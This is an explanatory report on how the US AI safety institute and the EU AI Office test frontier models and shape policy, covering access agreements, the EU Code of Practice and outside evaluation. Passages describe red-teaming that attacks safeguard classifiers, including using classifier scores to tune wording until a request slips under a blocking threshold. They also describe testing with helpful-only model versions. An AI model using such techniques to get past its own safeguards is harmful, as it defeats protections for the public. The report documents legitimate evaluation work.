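# How AI Safety Institutes Link Research and Policy: The EU AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute

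## What AI safety institutes do and how the two examples began

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that evaluates advanced AI models, researches better ways of evaluating them, and advises on standards and policy. The British and American governments announced the first two in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counts seven jurisdictions that had an institute or something close to one within a year, including the United States and the European Union. The US AI Safety Institute, which has since changed its name twice, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Commerce Department, and relies on companies' agreement to test their unreleased models. By contrast, the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, has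 had the legal power since August 2026 to require companies to provide documents and access.

### Why governments wanted testers of their own

Nearly everything known about a new AI model comes from the company that trained it. Its engineers know what data went in, how the model behaves before they add safeguards, and how it did on their own tests. Outsiders see the finished product, which usually refuses the requests a safety tester would want to try. An official who wondered in early 2023 whether a chatbot could help someone break into a power company's network could ask the developer or one of the few nonprofit groups that had just begun testing models. Araujo and colleagues think independent groups alone would have struggled to keep pace with the industry.

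In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press reporter Garance Burke describes how US government researchers test car safety. They run cars into walls with dummies inside, share the data with the public and set national standards. They can do this because cars are on sale to anybody, but a government can't buy an AI model that a company has not yet released. To test one early, it needs either the company's cooperation or a law.

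The British government acted first, announcing a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 to concentrate its work on the most advanced models. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, then turned it into the UK AI Safety Institute, which it announced around the time of the international AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park that November. Araujo and colleagues do not try to explain why other governments copied the idea. Part of the answer is in the declaration signed at Bletchley, where governments wrote that the capabilities of the most advanced models were "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". If that is right, reading a company's paperwork is not enough to determine whether a model is dangerous, and somebody has to test it.

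An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. A tester might give the model fifty computer-security puzzles and count the ones it solves, or spend a week trying to get it to answer requests it normally refuses. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation by an outside body before the company releases the model, when the company can still fix a fault quietly. Testing at this stage matters more for open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because no one can recall the downloaded copies.

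Institutes focus mostly on frontier models, the most capable at a given time. The signatories at Bletchley meant models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", but a model that qualified in November 2023 would now be far behind the frontier. Officials who want to attach consequences to the label need a firmer definition. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking ability. EU lawmakers chose a quantity of computation as their criterion.

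### An institute without a regulator's powers

Araujo and colleagues treat the British, American and Japanese institutes as a first wave. All three had technical staff inside government, a mandate that covered only the safety of advanced AI, and no power to regulate. They also shared three functions. Research means learning, mostly by experiment, what models can do and how to make them safer. Standards work turns that knowledge into procedures for others to follow, though the American institute's procedures are voluntary for companies. Cooperation means sharing methods and results with companies, universities and other governments.

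The US institute's recent output includes examples of each. NIST's news page lists an April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. It also lists draft guidance on measuring "uplift", which is how much a model adds to what a person could do unaided. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The page also lists joint work with the British institute.

Evaluation is part of all this work. An experiment on a model is research, a write-up of how to run it can become a standard, and two governments that run the same test can compare their results. Araujo and colleagues add that evaluations suit officials in particular because a pass or a fail can trigger an action that people have agreed on beforehand. If nobody has agreed on an action, what happens next depends on who reads the result.

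First-wave institutes, unlike regulators, cannot order companies to do something or punish them for refusing. Araujo and colleagues think this was mostly an advantage. An agency with those powers has to follow procedures that keep its decisions fair and open but slow it down, and it attracts political fights. A small group of specialists without them had a better chance of keeping up with a field that changes faster than most areas of policy.

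Araujo and colleagues weaken the argument themselves when they suggest that institutes probably found it easier to negotiate access because companies that refused risked tougher enforcement later. If so, an institute without powers depends for its influence on companies expecting a future regulator, and it should lose some of that influence once they stop expecting one. Critics cited in the paper also worry that an institute so close to the industry may not stay impartial. The paper dates from October 2024, when the institutes were very new and only the British one had published much about actual evaluations, so its description of the other two rests largely on plans.

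### From access to decision

When an AI safety institute's work goes well, it has four steps. A company gives the institute access to a model, and the institute's staff test it and write up their findings. Then somebody acts on the findings: the company changes the model, a standards group changes a recommended procedure, or a government department makes a decision it would not otherwise have made.

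Suppose a company called Alder plans to release a model on 1 June and gives an institute a test account on 5 May. If the account runs the model with its public safeguards on, the testers will learn how often it refuses requests, but little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. If Alder keeps training the model until 25 May, the testers will have examined an earlier version than the one it releases.

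The testers give the model 50 tasks, each of which is to break into a computer they have deliberately left insecure. It succeeds at 8. One tester suspects that poor tools are limiting the model and gives it better ones and more attempts, and it then succeeds at 21. If time had run out after the first round, the institute would have reported too low an estimate of the model's hacking ability. The institute could also overestimate that ability, because the model may have found some of the answers online instead of working them out.

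The testers then write a report. A result such as "solved 21 of 50 tasks" means little to a minister on its own. It is more useful if the testers include results for last year's models and a human beginner, and if the report reaches the people who protect hospital networks before 1 June. The report may not reach them if Alder's agreement with the institute keeps the findings confidential or if officials classify them.

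If the report is good and arrives on time, Alder might delay the release by two weeks and train the model to refuse such tasks. The government's cybersecurity agency might press hospitals to install overdue updates. The drafters of a testing standard might add the second round, with the better tools, to their recommended procedure. But Alder might instead release the model on 1 June as planned. Staff at the US institute could then only tell other officials. Staff at the EU AI Office could first question Alder and then, if they found that it had breached its duties or that the risk was serious enough, require it to restrict or withdraw the model in Europe.

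Even a success may leave little trace, because Alder can fix the fault without saying who found it.

### The US institute and its three names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within days of the president's executive order on AI, and placed it in NIST. NIST develops measurement methods and voluntary standards, but it does not license AI models or fine the companies that make them. No act of Congress created the institute, so it had no statutory power over AI companies. A later administration could also change its name and purpose without asking Congress, and the Trump administration has changed the name twice.

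The institute's leaders set out their original aims in a May 2024 strategy, which Araujo and colleagues quote at length. The leaders wanted tests and benchmarks that would help find "practical solutions for both near and long-term AI safety challenges". They planned to test advanced models before deployment, and to research technical safeguards and how developers could keep their models secure.

Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, announced the first change on 3 June 2025. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" in his description. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. On its page for the renamed body, NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, the agency introduced it as industry's "primary point of contact" within the government. The centre's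 own list of priorities shows how far the emphasis had moved. In a presentation to an advisory committee, NIST (2026) gave five focus areas for CAISI:

- the spread of AI through the US economy
- an international environment that favours the adoption of American AI
- competition with China
- the secure deployment of American AI
- its protection from adversaries

The word "safety" is not among them.

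The second change followed an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which the White House titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", but leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to the lawyer Jennifer Dickey in *AI by any other name?*. By the following afternoon, NIST had retitled the general page on AI it had kept since 2017 *Super intelligence*. The institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's page on the institute doesn't date this change, but it must have happened within two weeks of the order, because Reuters used the new name on 12 October in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Some other agencies were still writing "AI" in December,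 according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

The second renaming seems to have changed little besides the wording. The current mission statement, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still begins with the line about industry's point of contact, and its list of duties closely follows the one the Commerce Department issued in June 2025. Staff are to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and help industry develop voluntary standards. They are also to assess foreign systems, including for hidden backdoors, and coordinate testing with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.

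The testing in the 2024 strategy has survived, but its purpose has narrowed. The first leaders wrote of near and long-term safety, while the present text refers to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That list does not include loss of human control over a model, which the Bletchley signatories named as a concern, although "such as" leaves room for it. Staff are also to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, a duty that would have looked odd in 2023. NIST names no particular law, but the EU's is an obvious candidate.

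### The EU AI Office and the law behind it

The European Commission created the EU AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, before the final votes on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and gives the office its powers over companies.

The office supervises what the Act calls general-purpose AI models, which can competently do many different tasks and which other firms can build into many products, such as the models behind the large chatbots. The most capable of these models could pose what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security, that could spread through the products that depend on them. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, though the Act partly relaxes this requirement for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic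 risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

The law's drafters started from the amount of computation used in training to separate the two groups. The law presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in its training text). By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold.

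This threshold is useful because a company can calculate whether its model meets it before anyone has tested the model. But it is only a rough guide to danger, since two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ a good deal in what they can do, and better methods get more out of each operation. The threshold therefore creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider may argue that its model poses no such risk despite being above the line, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below it. The American test for "covered frontier models" instead measures one kind of dangerous ability directly, but somebody needs access to the model first, and outsiders cannot check a classified result.

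Araujo and colleagues note that the office resembles other institutes in having an AI safety unit, emphasizing the evaluation of general-purpose models and belonging to the international network of institutes. They still separate it from the first wave because it regulates. That distinction is sound, but they overstate the office's role when they write that it regulates the whole AI market in the EU. National authorities supervise most AI products under the Act, and the office's strongest powers concern general-purpose models.

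*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains how those powers escalate. Officials can demand documents and information from a provider. If that is not enough, they can evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts, with access that may extend to source code. Finally, they can require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, take the model off the market. These powers are backed by fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers' duties applied from August 2025, but the powers to enforce them applied only from 2 August 2026. In the year between, the office had to work with companies informally, guided by a voluntary Code of Practice.

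The US institute and the EU AI Office therefore test models for different reasons. The US institute can evaluate a model because a company offers it, or because officials want to examine a rival Chinese model that anyone can download. Under the Act, the EU AI Office's staff evaluate a model when they can't tell from the documents whether the provider is complying, or when the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office, warns of a systemic risk. The result can become evidence in a case against the company. Even so, neither government requires companies to get permission before releasing a model. Trump's June 2026 order, by its own terms, cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, and the AI Act has no licensing step for general-purpose models.

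Using these legal powers also requires people who can read the documents and run the tests. Less than three months before the powers took effect, Christoph described the unit for systemic-risk models as small and the pool of outside experts able to assess a frontier model as even smaller.

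## How the US institute gained access to companies' models

No law required companies to show the US institute anything, so its staff had to ask for access. With colleagues at NIST, they set up a large research group, the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which almost any competent organisation could join. They also negotiated separate agreements with companies that train frontier models. Only these agreements let government testers examine models before release, so Consortium membership, though far more common, can sound more significant than it is.

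### The Consortium

NIST advertised the Consortium on 2 November 2023 and gave organisations 75 days to apply. It received more than 600 letters of interest, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*. By 8 February 2024 the agency had admitted over 200 members, and the total later passed 280. AIwire (2024) listed Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the first members, along with the Canadian developer Cohere and Hugging Face, whose website hosts open-weight models. Many other members do not build such models, including BP, the Cleveland Clinic, several universities and a company that provides mental health care for children.

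Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, the usual contract when a US federal laboratory works with an outside partner. They contribute expertise, products, data or models. Some explained their reasons in NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives*. Elizabeth Barnes, founder of the testing group METR, wanted to advance evaluation as a science. Others were interested in standards, and a company with a product to sell has good reason to give some staff time for a say in future ones. Adobe's Grace Yee looked forward to guidance on authenticating digital content and mentioned the open standard that Adobe already promotes for it. David Zapolsky of Amazon wrote of helping to inform international standards "in the interest of our customers".

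The Consortium's output is harder to trace. NIST gave it nine areas of work, including testing environments, workforce skills and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Members first met in person in December 2024, at the University of Maryland. In its account of the Consortium, last updated in March 2025, NIST does not name any finished guidelines or benchmarks. This is weak evidence that the Consortium produced little, since members may have helped with documents that NIST published under its own name. But the work does seem to have slowed or stopped afterwards, because NIST staff wrote in the *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, that they expected activities to "resume in earnest" that August.

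On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the Consortium the NIST AI Consortium and added AI adoption and the promotion of American technology to its goals. It now has six task groups. One drafts testing standards for private standards bodies to develop further, and another designs templates for documenting models and datasets. A group on chemical and biological security from the old Consortium is restarting. Existing members can stay if they sign a contract amendment.

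The amendment restricts members' public statements about the Consortium to one set paragraph, which includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". A developer could therefore join the Consortium without NIST testing its models.

### The agreements with five developers

On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum would give the institute access to the company's major new models for testing before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also study how to evaluate and reduce risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. SC Media reported that Anthropic had already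 let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and that the British institute had shared its results with the US institute.

The memoranda remained in place after the change of president, but in revised form. On 5 May 2026 the institute, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the parties had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson confirming that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs".

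Neither NIST nor the spokesperson explained which clauses had changed, or when. In its 2024 announcement, NIST emphasized safety research "across a range of risk areas", while in 2026 it emphasized national security and giving the government a clear understanding of how American AI compares with that of other countries.

Within a week the Commerce Department had taken its announcement down. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported that on 11 May the link led to an error message, and later to the institute's own website. The department and the White House did not immediately answer her questions. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* noted that the three companies had not commented publicly on the change, and that it did not necessarily mean the testing was cancelled.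 It probably was not, since that summer two people familiar with the institute's work told the AI policy publication Transformer that testing was continuing (*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). The department had still not explained why it removed the page.

### What an agreement covers

NIST has described the agreements in press releases, and three of the companies have described their side in blog posts, but none of these documents reproduces the text of an agreement. Some terms are therefore known only from one party, and a few are not publicly known.

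NIST's 2024 announcement promises access to "major new models" before release, but it does not define "major" or set a number of days, which seems to leave a good deal to the company. The timing has varied. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave American and British testers access at several stages of development. They could attack early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters meant to catch attempts to get dangerous help from a model, before the company put them into service. With ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, the US institute's staff used early access to learn how the system was built but carried out their attacks on the released version, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Early access gave them time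 to prepare, but the public was already using the product when they found its flaws.

What testers can learn also depends on which version of a model they get. NIST wrote in 2026 that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, but it did not identify the exceptions. Anthropic supplied versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could develop an attack on an easy target and then adapt it to harder ones. Some were "helpful-only" versions, which have not learned to refuse. Testers can use these to measure what the model can do when it does not refuse, and to judge whether an attack on the protected version has extracted an answer as harmful as the helpful-only version's or only a vague one.

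Anthropic also gave testers descriptions of how its safeguards work, a record of known weaknesses, and the specific requests its policies prohibit. It let them see the scores its classifiers gave to each attempt as well. Suppose a classifier blocks anything it scores above 0.5, and a tester's first attempt scores 0.98. If a small change of wording lowers the score to 0.71, the tester can see that the change helped, while an outsider without the scores would learn only that both attempts had failed.

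Anthropic said it gave this access to both the American and British institutes. OpenAI was more specific, and most of the deepest access it described went to the British institute. That institute could read the reasoning of OpenAI's internal safety monitors, and OpenAI turned off the system that would normally have banned its accounts. OpenAI doesn't mention giving the US institute the same access.

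After testing, the results go to the company and to parts of the government. NIST wrote in 2026 that specialists from other agencies can join an evaluation and that they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government that the institute convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. NIST did not promise in either release to publish anything.

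The institute gives the company advice, which the company can ignore. The two firms that have written about the process at length say they acted on it. OpenAI fixed the flaws that the institute reported in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. Anthropic was in daily contact with testers during critical phases, and after one attack it redesigned part of its safeguards instead of just blocking that specific attack.

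The protection of secrets is the least documented part of these arrangements. An unprotected version of a frontier model is valuable to competitors and dangerous if misused, yet NIST has not explained in its releases how testers must store what they receive, or whether a company may object to publication. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports handing over a model's weights. "Access" may often mean an account on the company's servers, which would solve much of the security problem. Even less is public about the later government-wide framework for reviewing models before release. In August 2026 the White House declined to disclose its contents or its participants, according to Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026).

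Either side can probably leave the testing agreements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the original memoranda as not legally binding. NIST did not use those words, but it mentioned no minimum term and no penalty for leaving, and OpenAI itself calls the agreements voluntary. A company might still hesitate to leave, because the institute is part of the Commerce Department, which also controls exports. In June 2026 the department used that power to make Anthropic suspend two models, even though Anthropic had been cooperating with the institute for almost two years. A testing agreement evidently does not protect a company from the rest of the government, and companies may reasonably wonder how the same officials would treat one that had left.

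### Why companies signed

The first reason the companies give for granting access is that governments have knowledge they lack. To find out whether its model gives accurate instructions for making a nerve agent, for example, a developer needs someone who can recognise an accurate answer. Many people with that knowledge work for governments and may not discuss it with outsiders. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, published on the day of the May 2026 announcement, argued that testing for national-security risks needs expertise "uniquely held" by the two institutes and the agencies they work with. Anthropic named expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system and how.

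Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, also cited access to classified systems as a reason for federal experts, rather than the states, to do this testing. His post, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), is partly lobbying, and all of these statements come from companies that want to look responsible. But expertise is still the most convincing reason they give, because they could point to flaws that government testers had found and their own staff had missed.

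Credibility is another reason for companies to give access. OpenAI wrote that outside analysis "builds accountability and trust in our systems", and Microsoft also hoped for public trust. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called third-party testing a "really important part of the AI ecosystem". *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government*, a commentary by Schwartz, suggested that a government stamp of approval would help OpenAI win trust, and that the company wouldn't want its rivals to get one first. The institute does not issue such a stamp, but a company can still tell its customers that government specialists have tried to break its product.

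As industry's main point of contact, the institute is also supposed to save developers from dealing separately with several departments. NIST mentions this benefit more than the companies do, although Lehane did ask for "a consistent and repeatable approach" to testing. A single point of contact is less useful if the people there have little influence. Transformer reported that the institute was only peripherally involved in officials' decision to restrict Anthropic's models in June.

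Companies may also sign in the hope of avoiding stricter rules, though they rarely give this as a reason. The timing of the agreements suggests such a motive. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) noted that California's legislators were due to vote, perhaps that same week, on a bill to regulate AI broadly. SC Media quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as welcoming his company's memorandum by saying "we think it's important that this happens at the national level". He may have been thinking of national expertise, or of keeping California from setting its own rules.

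The pattern recurred in May 2026. Axios noted that the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI came a day after reports that the Trump administration was considering some form of government clearance for new models. The reports cannot have caused the agreements, which would have taken more than a day to negotiate. But the companies may well have known what officials were discussing, which would support Araujo and colleagues' suggestion that companies cooperate partly because they expect tougher measures if they refuse.

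Writing for OpenAI, Lehane says the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced models and Congress should strengthen the institute. He wants one set of national rules instead of a "patchwork" of state laws, and thinks states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. He also supports requirements for independent audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection. He writes that OpenAI is in talks with the administration and others who are shaping the federal testing framework. Critics can fairly object that a company involved in such talks is likely to get rules it finds acceptable.

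### Can a voluntary tester be frank?

An institute that needs companies' consent to test their models is in a weak position. If its staff embarrass a company, the company can send its next model late, with all the safeguards on, or not at all. Testers know this, and may soften a report even if nobody threatens them.

There is little evidence that the institute has held back public criticism to keep its access to companies' models. It published its own evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had not given it any access that could be withdrawn. When the institute found flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, however, NIST referred readers in September 2025 to the companies' own blog posts for the details. Fear of losing access could explain this difference, but so could normal practice among security researchers, who usually let the maker of a product fix a flaw before describing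 it in public. The companies' posts were also fairly candid about what the testers had broken.

The institute's later silence is not good evidence of pressure from companies either, because according to Transformer, it was the administration that stopped the institute from publishing its model reports in June 2026. Critics quoted by ABC News that November feared that the institute's findings might be muted in deference to the industry, but their immediate worry was a new arrangement under which its officials informally report to a White House office. A regulator with full legal powers could come under the same political pressure.

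The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects more broadly in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on outside assessors they select. "Entirely" is an overstatement, since no company selected the US institute from a list of vendors. But each company decides whether the institute's testers get access, how early, and to which version of the model, and those decisions affect the result almost as much as choosing the tester would.

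Defenders of the voluntary approach reply that companies would cooperate less fully if they were compelled. A law can make a company hand over documents and give testers an account, but it is much harder to write one that makes engineers talk to testers every day, build special versions for them, or volunteer a list of weaknesses nobody had asked about. Once a finding can lead to a fine, a company's lawyers will want to read every answer before it goes out. OpenAI's staff wrote that continuing collaboration can "yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations", and Anthropic's staff drew much the same lesson from their work with the two institutes.

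The companies have an interest in saying so. They are also comparing long collaborations with short ones, not voluntary access with compulsory access, and a legal duty could last for years too. Their experience does show that companies can give very deep access voluntarily. Any claim that a legal duty would produce less access is so far mostly a guess about how lawyers and engineers would behave.

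The British institute better supports the case for voluntary access. It also has no direct regulatory powers, yet it has obtained some of the deepest access that any company has described. Transformer found that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 lists several vulnerabilities that British testers discovered, as does Anthropic's documentation for Mythos and Fable, the two models restricted in June. Neither company's documentation credits the US institute with finding any. Both institutes lack legal powers, so that alone can't explain the difference.

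Congress could combine legal duties with voluntary cooperation by requiring a minimum, such as a test account a month before release, and leaving companies free to offer more. A more modest bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, was before the House of Representatives in the summer of 2026. As Transformer describes it, the bill would mostly write the institute's present tasks into law, which would make the institute harder to abolish or sideline. Companies could still decline to take part.

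### Who remains outside

That freedom to decline matters because several important developers have no announced testing agreement. NIST's announcements name five companies, all American or American-owned. The five do not include Amazon, a Consortium member, or Meta and Nvidia, which joined the Consortium in 2024 and signed the White House's voluntary accord in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Any of these three may have a private arrangement with the institute, which does not identify every model it tests. Meta and Nvidia have both released open-weight models, for which testing before release matters most.

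No foreign developer appears on the list. Cohere is a Consortium member, and NIST encourages organisations outside the United States to apply, but membership does not give the institute access to their unreleased models. The staff download the weights of Chinese open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's. The developer can't refuse or ask for changes to the report, and the testers can remove the safeguards by retraining the model. But they have no internal documentation or engineer to call, and they get the model at the same time as everybody else, so if they find something dangerous, other people will already have the model.

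The institute learns least about a foreign model when the developer keeps the weights private and has signed no agreement with the institute. The institute's testers can then use the model only as ordinary customers, with the safeguards on, and only if the developer is willing to sell them access.

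## How the EU AI Office brought companies into its Code of Practice

Unlike the US institute, the EU AI Office could tell companies that legal duties were coming whether or not they cooperated. It still needed their help because the AI Act describes those duties in general terms. For example, providers must evaluate their models with systemic risk, but the Act does not specify how much time evaluators need or whether any should come from outside the company. The office began with simple pledges in the AI Pact, then involved companies in drafting the far more detailed Code of Practice.

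### The AI Pact

Companies use the Pact to prepare for the Act before all of it applies. The first signatories joined on 25 September 2024. There were 115, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, according to Agence Europe's *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories*. The European Commission now counts more than 230. Their pledges are not legally binding. Each company has promised to adopt a strategy for governing AI, to identify which of its systems the Act is likely to class as high-risk, and to teach its staff about AI. Over half have made further pledges, such as human oversight or labelling deepfakes.

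The Pact has little to do with frontier models. Many signatories, including IKEA, Porsche and Brittany Ferries, mainly use AI or sell products built on it. Meta and the French developer Mistral did not sign at the launch, though Meta said it might join later. The Commission's current list does not include Meta, Mistral, Anthropic or xAI. Signing the Pact, like joining the American Consortium, does not give government testers access to a company's models.

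### Thirteen authors and a thousand participants

On 30 July 2024, the office invited organisations to help draw up the Code. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session two months later, according to the Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). They came from AI developers, companies that build on other firms' models, trade associations, civil society and universities. National governments also took part, and public bodies from outside the EU sent observers.

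Independent experts wrote the Code, and the participants only commented on it. The office had appointed these experts to chair four working groups, and by the end there were 13 chairs and vice-chairs, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three covered the assessment of systemic risk, technical ways to reduce it, and how companies should govern it internally.

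The chairs published their first draft on 14 November 2024. Group members discussed it online, asked the chairs questions and answered polls, and the chairs received 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The second draft followed on 19 December. The third was due in mid-February but came out on 11 March 2025. The final Code, planned for May, appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before providers' duties began to apply.

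Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs in every round, starting on 23 October 2024, before the first draft. The office said it held these meetings because providers were the main group that would have to follow the Code. The workshops used Chatham House rules, which let people repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it, and the office promised to send high-level minutes to all participants. National governments had separate meetings too. The chairs did not announce plans for extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models until the third draft (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025).

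### What the three chapters cover

The transparency chapter gives providers a standard form for documenting a model. The copyright chapter describes how to meet the Act's requirement for a policy on complying with EU copyright law. Both are for all providers of general-purpose models, whereas the safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Its chairs assumed when writing it that 5 to 15 companies would have the extra duties for such models. In a statement published with *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the final text, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's computation threshold within a few years.

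A company that signs the safety chapter first writes a framework explaining how it will manage systemic risk. For each main risk, it defines measurable levels of model capability, including at least one its model has not yet reached, and describes the protection each level would require. Before releasing a model, it identifies and analyses the risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Before release, it also sends the EU AI Office a report justifying its decision.

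Every signatory must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

The US institute's mission statement gives examples of only the first and third. The company still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it has to defend them to officials who can now ask for more information.

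### How outside evaluation became a duty

Some developers were already inviting outsiders to test their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with the American and British institutes. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), which argues for mandatory outside testing, says that making it a general duty was arguably the most contentious part of the drafting.

The European Commission published the first draft in November 2024. Under it, signatories were to "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The chairs suggested the EU AI Office and suitable third parties as testers. They did not define "sufficient", and the broader measure called for independent assessment only "as appropriate". Beneath the text, they noted that they had not yet decided whether outside testing could sometimes be unnecessary or even counterproductive, or who would count as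 a suitable evaluator while the industry was still so immature.

By December the chairs had added more about what evaluators need. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) would have signatories promise them enough time, model access, engineering support and computing budget. Signatories would also work towards giving more evaluators "grey- and white-box access", a partial or full view of a model's inner workings, after weighing the security risk. The draft also had numerical targets for related work, including a potential target for larger companies to spend 10 percent of their research hours on exploratory safety research. The chairs removed all such targets from the third draft and told participants not to expect them in the final version.

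The third draft had separate measures for outside assessment before and after release, and people lobbied both for and against them. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that the Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing. It also cites the shortage of qualified assessors and the lack of settled criteria for judging whether an outside test is valid. It proposes making outside assessment optional, and encouraging it before release only if the model poses more risk than existing ones, the company lacks the expertise to assess it, and qualified assessors are available. A large developer with its own safety team could nearly always say that it had the expertise.

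Soder and Oueslati compared purely internal testing to letting companies write and grade their own exams. Evaluators of AI models have a lot of freedom to choose methods, so a company that wants a reassuring result has many ways to get one. They also pointed out that EU law already requires outside assessment of syringes and boilers. They proposed requiring it for AI models by default and exempting a company only if it had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor.

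The final wording is much closer to their proposal. Besides running its own tests, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risk, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which must either have completed the Code's full risk process or have been on the market before the Code was published. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. This exception resembles the first condition in the lobbying submission. The final Code omits the condition about in-house expertise.

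The second exception applies when a company has looked for evaluators early enough and failed to appoint any. The chairs give a public call lasting 20 business days, the four weeks that Soder and Oueslati had asked for, as an example of an adequate search. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The chairs considered at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests. If Alder, the imaginary company with a release planned for 1 June, has no evaluators yet, it would need to open its call for them in early April to fit in a four-week search and four weeks of testing. That schedule leaves no time for contracts or for fixing what the evaluators find. Evaluators using the account that Alder provided on 5 May would have about 19 working days, just short of the chairs' figure.

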